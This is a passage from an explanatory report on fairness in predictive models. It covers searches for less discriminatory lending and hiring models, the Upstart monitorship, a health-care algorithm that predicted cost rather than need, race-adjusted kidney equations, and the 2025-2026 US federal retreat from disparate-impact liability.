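Black and colleagues would therefore change the second step of a disparate-impact case. A company could not call its model necessary unless it had reasonably searched for alternatives. It would need a way to collect or estimate applicants' demographic data, measure disparities, search for less discriminatory models, and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Audits and impact assessments can reveal a disparity without obliging anyone to reduce it, and this duty would add that obligation.

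The change has some legal precedent. Soon after *Griggs*, several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. But in 1975 the Supreme Court described finding an alternative as the plaintiff's task, and Congress wrote a version of that approach into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Black and colleagues cite later decisions, including one from 2006, that still considered alternatives at the second step. This is the weakest part of their legal argument, because the statute gives the task to the plaintiff. Housing regulators also gave it to the plaintiff in 2013, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative. The proposed duty partly meets that concern, since a company would have to prove only that it searched properly.

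Another objection is that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is itself a racial preference. Black and colleagues reply that the developer considers race only when comparing models, and no decision about an individual depends on race. They distinguish this from the university admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, which used race to decide between applicants. They concede that training a model to equalize selection rates, as some fairness constraints require, may be harder to defend.

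### How a search runs

A basic search has five steps:

1. Set an accuracy floor, usually at or just below the current model's accuracy.
2. Train many candidates, varying the random seed, the sample of records, the inputs or the settings.
3. Discard candidates below the floor, and measure the gap in selection rates for the rest on held-out data, meaning records that played no part in training.
4. Pick the candidate with the smallest gap, and check it on a further set of records.
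5. Stop when another model is no longer worth the cost of training it.

The second check matters because the smallest of many measured gaps is usually small partly by luck.

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any of them, which suits organizations with few resources. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun developed a more exact method for simple linear models. As Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, this method uses mathematical optimization to find alternatives on a fixed dataset while limiting both false positives and false negatives.

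### How far a search can go

Laufer and colleagues proved that accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict only above a certain level of performance. They score a decision rule by its true-positive rate minus λ times its false-positive rate, where λ sets how much false positives count. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a rule with equal selection rates and at least the same score exists whenever the current score is no higher than:

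U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. For the example lender, if every mistake counts equally, λ is 600/1,400 and the threshold is 1 − (1,000/1,400) × 0.2 = 0.86, which is above the lender's score of 0.80.

Counting mistakes makes the same result easier to see. A perfect lender would approve 800 people in A and 600 in B. To approve the groups equally, it would have to make at least 200 mistakes, for instance by refusing 200 reliable payers in A. A lender that makes fewer than 200 mistakes would therefore have to make more to equalize the groups. The example lender already makes 280, so in principle it could approve both groups equally without making any more.

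This proves only that such a decision rule exists. Finding it might require knowing in advance who will repay, so real models may be unable to approximate it. Laufer and colleagues use the result to rebut a company that says its disparity is mathematically unavoidable.

They also proved that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a rule almost as good. A court could therefore hold a company liable only if it missed an alternative that would have reduced the disparity by some minimum amount.

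### When to stop

Skeptics object that a company could search forever, since the next model might always be better. Pace, who writes a financial services blog, complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays, Laufer and colleagues responded with a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2026).

The company first decides how much it costs to train another model and how much a smaller gap is worth. It should stop when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost. It can't know that expected improvement exactly, but it can calculate an upper bound:

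bound = u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Here u is the smallest gap so far, t is the number of models trained (at least two), and δ is the accepted risk that the bound will fail at some point in the search. The term in square brackets is an upper bound on the chance that the next model will have a smaller gap than the best one so far. Multiplying by u allows for the extreme case in which any better model would remove the gap completely. The bound remains valid even if the company checks it after every model. When data are limited, it also requires an assumption about how much smaller the best model's gap looks by chance than it really is.

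Suppose the example lender accepts a 5% risk, and its best model has a gap of 12 points:

| Models trained | Chance that the next is better, at most | Expected gain from the next, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 5.3 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 7% | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 points |

If a gain of less than one point isn't worth the cost of another model, the lender can stop after 87 models and show a court the calculation.

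Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three types of model, using public income, employment and mortgage data. They drew samples of 3,000 records, retrained each type 5,000 times per sample, and used the full datasets to measure the true disparities. The highest and lowest disparities were often about 20 points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percent. In several cases, the gain was already extremely small after fewer than ten.

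The upper bound fell more slowly than the true gain, so the rule generally made the search run tens of models too long, and even longer on the mortgage data. This hardly mattered in the tests, where each model cost about $0.00004 to train. But lenders may train on millions of records, which raises the cost and probably makes retrained models more similar. A bank therefore shouldn't treat 60 as a standard number.

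The calculation also covers only the kind of variation the company tried. A lender that changed only the random seed could not use it to show that dropping an input wouldn't help.

### Gains that disappear on new data

A model may have a small gap on the data used to choose it and a larger one on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues tested this by choosing the model with the smallest gap among up to 100 candidates, then measuring its gap again on separate data. On census income data, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also performed better overall, but logistic regression, a simpler method, performed significantly worse. The search had no minimum accuracy requirement, which would have guarded against such a loss.

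The search did not significantly reduce disparity on the German Credit dataset, which is small and had little disparity to begin with. The skeptics' concern is therefore justified for small datasets, and a company with few records is unlikely to gain much from retraining alone.

Plaintiffs can also find alternatives that work only on existing data. If no two applicants are identical, someone who has seen the outcomes can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. For example, the rule could approve everyone who repaid in the first dataset and everyone in the second, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must judge whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, which can't be determined from measurements on existing data.

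Even an honest search will often reject the model that later turns out to be best. On the census data, the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the separate data in only 30% to 73% of searches, depending on the method. Black and colleagues would let plaintiffs use a rejected model as evidence against a company, while Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for considering one. A court could address both concerns by asking what the company's data showed when it chose.

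### The review of Upstart

The most detailed public account of a search for less discriminatory alternatives to a working lending model comes from Upstart, an online lender that accepted an outside review in 2020. Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center worried that Upstart's use of education data put borrowers of color at a disadvantage, and the two groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

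Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, adjusted so that colleges serving mostly minority students were equal to the others on average.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) found no evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race or sex. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for White applicants, which met the monitor's criterion for searching for a less discriminatory model. Upstart replied that such gaps are "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

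The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings. Upstart measured accuracy with an error score that covered both defaults and early repayments. The score varied between test sets, and the standard error of its average was 10 points. The monitor therefore accepted an alternative if its average error was no more than 10 points worse than the current model's. Two candidates stood out:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
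|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point margin | Yes | No |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor preferred Model 2, which predicted defaults as well as the current model. The profit estimates assumed that the current model's predictions were correct, so they may overstate the losses. In a separate test, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the development period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. But the monitor had used some of those later loans to decide which inputs to remove, which weakens the result.

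Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The search had taken almost two years. Black and colleagues argue that Upstart could probably have found an alternative sooner and more cheaply if it had been required to look for one from the start.

### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected the accuracy margin, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart prefers to compare two models directly on the same test sets, and it argued that its investors depend on the most accurate predictions possible. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* adds that Upstart offered an alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparity, but the monitor did not validate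 that claim.

Upstart has the better statistical argument. A direct comparison can detect a small but consistent loss of accuracy, while a model within the monitor's margin could still be slightly worse every year. The margin also depends on how the company runs its tests. With 15 test sets instead of five, the margin would have been about 5 points, though Model 2 would still have passed.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, has the better practical argument. Developers tune the current model for one particular score, so alternatives usually score a little lower. A company that rejects every lower-scoring model will rarely adopt any alternative, and Relman Colfax warns that testing could become "window-dressing". It also acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

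The review therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Black and colleagues start from. The search found a less discriminatory model with comparable accuracy, but none that matched the current model on Upstart's own measure. A duty limited to equally accurate models might have changed nothing at Upstart. A broader duty would have to specify how much accuracy a company must give up.

Federal regulators never settled that question. In 2023, Patrice Ficklin, a senior CFPB official, called rigorous searches "a critical component" of fair-lending compliance, but a year later Relman Colfax was still asking for formal guidance on how to judge alternatives. Federal credit rules stopped recognizing disparate impact in 2026, which undercut the CFPB's expectation that lenders would search. The argument for a duty to search is now stronger for employers than for lenders, because the Civil Rights Act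 itself makes employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative.

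## The case for changing what is predicted, or not predicting

A search for less discriminatory models compares candidates that all predict the same target variable. If that variable is a poor measure of what the decision is about, every candidate has the same flaw, and the most accurate one may be the most biased. Some critics think many biased systems accurately predict the wrong thing, and that a fairness constraint doesn't fix this underlying problem. They would change the target or, for some decisions, stop using predictions.

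### A program that ranked patients by cost

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) examined software that picks patients for these programs. They studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrollment. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

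The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia. The scores didn't reflect this because the algorithm predicted cost, and Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other possible explanations, such as difficulty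 with transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

A simple example shows how an accurate cost prediction can be unfair. Suppose that care for patients in group B costs only 80% as much as care for equally sick patients in group A, because B's patients have more trouble getting it. A program admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least 100:

| Patient's group | Need | Predicted cost | Admitted |
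|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| B | 100 | 80 | No |
| B | 120 | 96 | No |
| B | 125 | 100 | Yes |

Patients in B must be 25% sicker to get in, yet an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would find no error.

A fairness constraint would not fix the ranking. Demographic parity might admit more patients from B, but it would still choose the most expensive patients in B and pass over a very sick person who rarely sees a doctor. Equalized odds would compare the groups' error rates in predicting who becomes expensive, and the model makes few such errors. Lowering B's cutoff to 80 would work here, but only because everyone in B costs exactly 80% as much as an equally sick patient in the other group. It would also require the program to treat patients differently by race.

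### What a new target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without the bias by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate.

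They then trained three models in the same way on the same records, changing only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target variable | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
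| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the selected patients accounted for about a quarter less spending. A search that only accepted models that predicted cost as well as the current one would have rejected the illness model, even though it was better at finding sick people.

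Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new version still did not use race as an input, so a hospital could adopt it without separate thresholds for Black and White patients.

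Patients may never have benefited from the corrected algorithm. In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm, to show that it did not discriminate or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In February 2024, Obermeyer told a Senate Finance Committee hearing that he did not know whether the company was selling the corrected version or the original (*Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, hearing transcript, 2026). He believed that health systems were still using cost-predicting algorithms, and said that none of the companies involved had publicly disavowed them.

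In the written testimony *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) proposed requiring developers to state exactly what their products predict. A company could not then sell a cost prediction as a measure of "health needs". Buyers could check this without seeing how the model works, so developers would not have to reveal trade secrets.

At least one working system uses a target other than cost. The Hilltop Institute, a research center in Maryland, scores Medicare patients every month on their risk of an avoidable hospital visit or stay. Its *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (2024) reports no meaningful bias by race or sex. But the institute was assessing its own model, and hospital use, like cost, depends partly on who can get care.

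Nobody knows how many systems have the wrong target. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide from Obermeyer's research group, describes this problem as far more common than worse performance for one group of people. That judgment is based on the algorithms the researchers happened to study.

### Race in kidney equations

Kidney specialists corrected a biased formula and compensated some of the people it had harmed. The formula estimated the right thing, kidney function, but one of its inputs, race, biased the estimate. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains that the adjustment for race made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the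 same age, sex and creatinine level.

Adjusting estimates of kidney function for race could delay a transplant. Patients with advanced kidney disease can start to build up waiting time once their estimated filtration rate falls below 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. One common equation, from 2009, multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159, so a patient with an estimate of 18 got 20.9 and did not yet qualify. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner without the adjustment. It also found that common estimates did not match directly measured kidney function well.

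In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, banned equations that include race. The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black candidates had already lost. A second rule, effective January 2023, required every kidney transplant program to find its affected candidates and apply to have their waiting time corrected. Programs had a year to review their lists.

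Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the second rule, using records from January 2022 to June 2025. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports that more than 21,000 candidates got back waiting time, typically 1.7 years. The rule was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates. Moving one person up the list presumably makes someone else wait longer, but the delay would be spread over many people, and overall transplant rates were rising slightly.

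Many people were still left out. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 received extra time. Of the rest, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died. The credit also could not help patients who were never put on the list, perhaps because the old equation made them look too healthy to refer.

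The OPTN could compensate people because it could rerun the formula on old blood tests and restore the waiting time they had lost in the queue. Few other organizations could do the same. A hospital, for instance, can recalculate old care-management scores but can't supply the care a patient missed.

### The argument against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that some decisions should not depend on predictions at all. By predictive optimization they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. They examined eight applications, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-welfare score, and made seven objections:

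- **Decisions.** An accurate prediction may not indicate what to do. A court might correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing without knowing whether a reminder would be enough.
- **Targets.** Records rarely measure what the decision-maker cares about.
- **Changing populations.** The people a model judges may differ from the people in its training data.
- **Limits to prediction.** Much of what happens to a person is not foreseeable from any available data.
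- **Group differences.** Technical corrections can't remove disparities that come from unequal conditions in society.
- **Appeals.** Giving people a real chance to contest decisions takes the time and money that the model was supposed to save.
- **Gaming.** People change their behavior to get a better score, which makes the score less informative.

Wang and colleagues found that these objections applied to all eight applications and that redesign would not easily answer them. They therefore want developers to justify such a system before anyone uses it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a milder approach and offers questions to help a team decide whether a task suits prediction and whether its data are good enough.

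The objection about decisions applies even to the corrected care-management algorithm, because the sickest patients may not be the ones extra nursing would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume they are, because estimating the benefit for each patient is much harder.

Other objections to prediction are weaker for loans than for jobs. Lenders have to form some view of who will repay, and default is close to what they want to know, so an imperfect forecast may still be better than none. Employers have no direct record of who was a good employee.

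### When no better target exists

Changing the target works only if someone has recorded a better one. Obermeyer testified that no dataset contains a variable called "future health needs". A count of chronic illnesses is closer to need than cost is, but patients who rarely see a doctor also receive fewer diagnoses. Creating a better measure takes medical expertise and repeated testing, and people may disagree about what to measure. Care-management programs exist partly to save money, so there was some reason to predict cost.

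Targets are more trustworthy when they record what happened to a patient, regardless of which treatment a doctor chose. Obermeyer and colleagues in the US and Sweden have trained a model to predict sudden cardiac death from the heart's electrical signal. About 300,000 Americans die this way each year, and up to a third of patients who receive an implanted defibrillator never need it. Training on sudden deaths could reveal doctors' mistakes that a model trained to predict who gets a defibrillator would copy. Obermeyer reports that his model predicts far better than current methods. Much of the objection about decisions also doesn't apply here, because there is a specific treatment for the risk the model predicts.

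If nobody can find a good target, the hospital has a reason to distrust the model and a stronger case for dropping it. Without the model, it would still have to choose patients for a limited number of places.

### What replaces the model

Abandoning a model often returns the decision to people, and the care-management study suggests that they may not do better. Doctors in that study made the final enrollment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have made it 26.9%. But the doctors were working from the algorithm's scores, so the study does not show whom they would have chosen without them.

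Katherine Baicker, an economist, told the same Senate hearing that experience with recent patients can bias doctors, and that algorithms could help offset this. Employers and mortgage underwriters have also treated similar applicants unequally without software influencing their decisions.

Amsterdam abandoned a model for welfare applications after trying to make it fair. An organization that drops a model has other options besides personal judgment. A hospital could offer extra care to everyone with at least a set number of chronic illnesses, hold a lottery among eligible patients, or pay for more places. Simple rules are easier to inspect and contest than a machine-learning model, but they can still discriminate, as Duke Power's diploma requirement and the published kidney equation did.

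Wang and colleagues are right to ask developers to justify a model, but anyone who proposes a replacement should have to justify it too. A hospital could apply a simple rule, a lottery and a model with a new target to last year's patients, then compare how sick the chosen patients were in each group. It could also ask doctors to choose from the same records without seeing any scores, to find out whether their judgment was better.

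## The case against correcting for group outcomes

Opponents of correcting for group outcomes want employers, lenders and hospitals to judge everyone by the same standard, and would leave the resulting differences between groups alone unless someone intended them. They think it is a mistake for a hospital to choose between a lottery and a prediction model by comparing how each treats Black and White patients. Their case is partly statistical and partly legal, and the legal part has shaped US federal policy since April 2025.

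### One threshold for equal risks

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues defend applying a single threshold to everyone when risk estimates are accurate. Suppose a lender gains g from a repaid loan and loses l on a default. An applicant with probability p of repaying is worth lending to if

p × g − (1 − p) × l ≥ 0, which means p ≥ l / (g + l)

If a default costs three times as much as a good loan earns, the lender should approve anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. The applicant's group doesn't appear in the formula. But a lender that follows this rule with perfectly accurate estimates can still produce large gaps between groups:

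| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 200 | Approve |
| 80% | 200 | 400 | Approve |
| 50% | 200 | 400 | Refuse |

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| True-positive rate | 700 / 800 = 87.5% | 500 / 700 = 71% |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 200 = 50% | 100 / 300 = 33% |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 700 / 800 = 87.5% | 500 / 600 = 83% |

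This lender fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though applicants with the same risk always get the same decision. It fails them only because the two groups have different mixes of risk. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. An average over everyone above the cutoff is weak evidence of whether the lender held people near the cutoff to the same standard.

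To raise B's true-positive rate to 87.5%, the lender would have to approve about 225 of B's applicants who have a 50% chance of repaying, while refusing everyone in A with the same chance. About half of those 225 would default. Error rates can also change even if the lender treats people exactly as before. If advertising brought in another 400 applicants from B with a 90% chance of repaying, B's true-positive rate would rise to 81%, but the lender would still refuse everyone it had refused before.

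The argument is sound for a lender that knows each applicant's true risk. In practice, a single threshold can hide a flawed score, as it did in the care-management program. A lender could also ignore income and score applicants by their neighborhood's average repayment rate. The scores might be right on average for each group, but the lender would turn away reliable borrowers in poor neighborhoods. An error-rate gap is therefore a reason to check the target and the inputs, but it doesn't by itself prove that the lender used a double standard.

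The single-threshold argument does not always favor ignoring protected attributes, because a firm sometimes cannot both treat equal risks equally and ignore group membership. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in COMPAS because reoffending scores that ignore sex are less accurate. US employment law is stricter. In 1978 the US Supreme Court barred Los Angeles's water and power department from making women pay more into its pension plan, even though women live longer on average.

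### How liability might cause discrimination

The Office of Legal Counsel makes the legal argument most fully in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9 written for the EEOC. Title VII is the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The Office argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, and that an employer that risks a lawsuit over its statistics can protect itself by hiring according to race until the disparity is gone. In its view, the government would then be pushing private firms into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government to practice.

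The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office takes the case to show that fear of liability can lead employers to decide by race even when they have done nothing wrong.

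The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose hidden intent, with three limits:

1. **Justification.** An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are job-related.
2. **Cause.** The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
3. **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice would reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

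A résumé screener whose scores correlate with job performance would easily meet the first standard. Applicants would find it hard to meet the third without access to the vendor's model or data.

More important for engineers, the Office also contends that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. When two models are equally accurate, choosing the one with the smaller racial gap might fit that description. Yet under the third limit, refusing an equally good alternative can be evidence of discriminatory intent. An employer could therefore be suspected of intentional discrimination whichever model it picks, and the Office doesn't explain how to avoid this.

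### What the federal government has changed

| Date | Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14281 | Tells agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority |
| December 2025 | Justice Department rule | Removes disparate impact from the department's rules for recipients of federal money |
| April 22, 2026, in force July 21 | CFPB rule on credit discrimination | Removes disparate impact from Regulation B |
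| June 9, 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel opinion | Tells the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional |

The executive order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. It pushes agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions based on disparate-impact claims, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*. It also calls on the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect depends on what agencies do.

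Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate-impact liability. A new CFPB rule, summarized in the bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the act does not recognize such liability. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve disadvantaged borrowers. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

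The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintended effects because it bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains. The argument has some force because the Supreme Court relied partly on phrases about effects that the credit act lacks when it recognized disparate impact in employment and housing law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* counters that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently accepted the effects test for 50 years.

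The EEOC had begun to pull back from disparate-impact claims before the June opinion. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the agency would close pending complaints based on such claims, leaving workers to sue on their own. The opinion then condemned both the 1978 guidelines and separate rules that encourage voluntary affirmative action. The EEOC has since moved to rescind the 1978 guidelines.

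Other agencies are making similar changes. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* describes a further HUD proposal, from August 2026, that covers recipients of HUD funding. The January proposal was still pending when that piece was written.

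### What survives

The June opinion left Title VII and private lawsuits intact, according to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It also doesn't address age discrimination, so it doesn't affect the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court.

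Borrowers' protection from disparate impact now depends on the type of loan. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and HUD can't undo that decision by changing its rules. The act applies to mortgages, but not to ordinary car loans or credit cards. For those, a borrower would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or sue under state law. A borrower who challenges the CFPB's reading has some chance, because since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

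Patients have fewer legal options. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers hospitals that take federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can't sue under it over disparate impact. Patients therefore depend on federal agencies to enforce any disparate-impact rules that remain.

By contrast, AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade group, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability in lending, while an attempt in Delaware stalled. New Jersey's rules date from December 2025 and also cover jobs and housing. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 stating that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable.

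### The lawsuits

Two suits challenge the CFPB rule. Two fair-housing groups and two consultancies filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue that the bureau exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and skipped required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360 also covered the second suit in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

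Fifteen states and the District of Columbia have sued HUD over guidance from September 2025. Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD's fair housing policy* (2026) reports that they object that HUD threatened to decertify state agencies that enforce fair-housing law. According to the National Law Review, they also allege that HUD forbids those agencies to pursue disparate-impact claims even where state law allows them.

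Lenders are using the federal government's argument against the states. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit filed on September 3. The association alleges that the rule lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and doesn't require the challenger to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. It also alleges that the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. If the first two allegations are accurate, the rule has a real weakness. Census figures don't show who applied or how likely they were to repay, so a lender could face a claim over a gap its own decisions did not cause.

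### How strong is the legal argument?

The Office's standard for justification is hard to reconcile with *Griggs* because it would presume that diploma requirements and aptitude tests like Duke Power's are job-related. Congress also passed the 1991 amendments partly to restore the *Griggs* definition of business necessity, which a 1989 decision had weakened.

*Griggs* also imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that this finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the justices' suspicion, but they did not require proof of likely intent for liability. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) defends the broader rule in housing because it covers unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility that are hard to prove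 directly.

The constitutional argument is stronger. The Supreme Court left the constitutional question open in *Ricci*, and in 2015 it warned that liability based on statistics alone could lead firms to adopt quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office wants the same approach for employment, and the current Court might agree.

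The evidence from hiring doesn't clearly support the Office's prediction about incentives. Kline and colleagues found that large employers still contacted Black-named applicants less often, even after decades of disparate-impact liability. One would not expect this if fear of lawsuits had led most of them to favor Black applicants. Many newer language models do slightly favor Black names, but nobody has shown that legal liability caused this.

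### Testing, training and deciding

Developers who want to correct a model need to know when the law lets them use protected attributes. That depends on whether they use the attributes to test the model, train it, or make decisions about people.

| Use | Example | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Compare approval rates by race | Generally lawful, but many lenders may not ask applicants their race | Allowed for bias detection if strictly necessary |
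| Train | Reweigh past records by race | Unsettled | Data use allowed for bias correction if strictly necessary |
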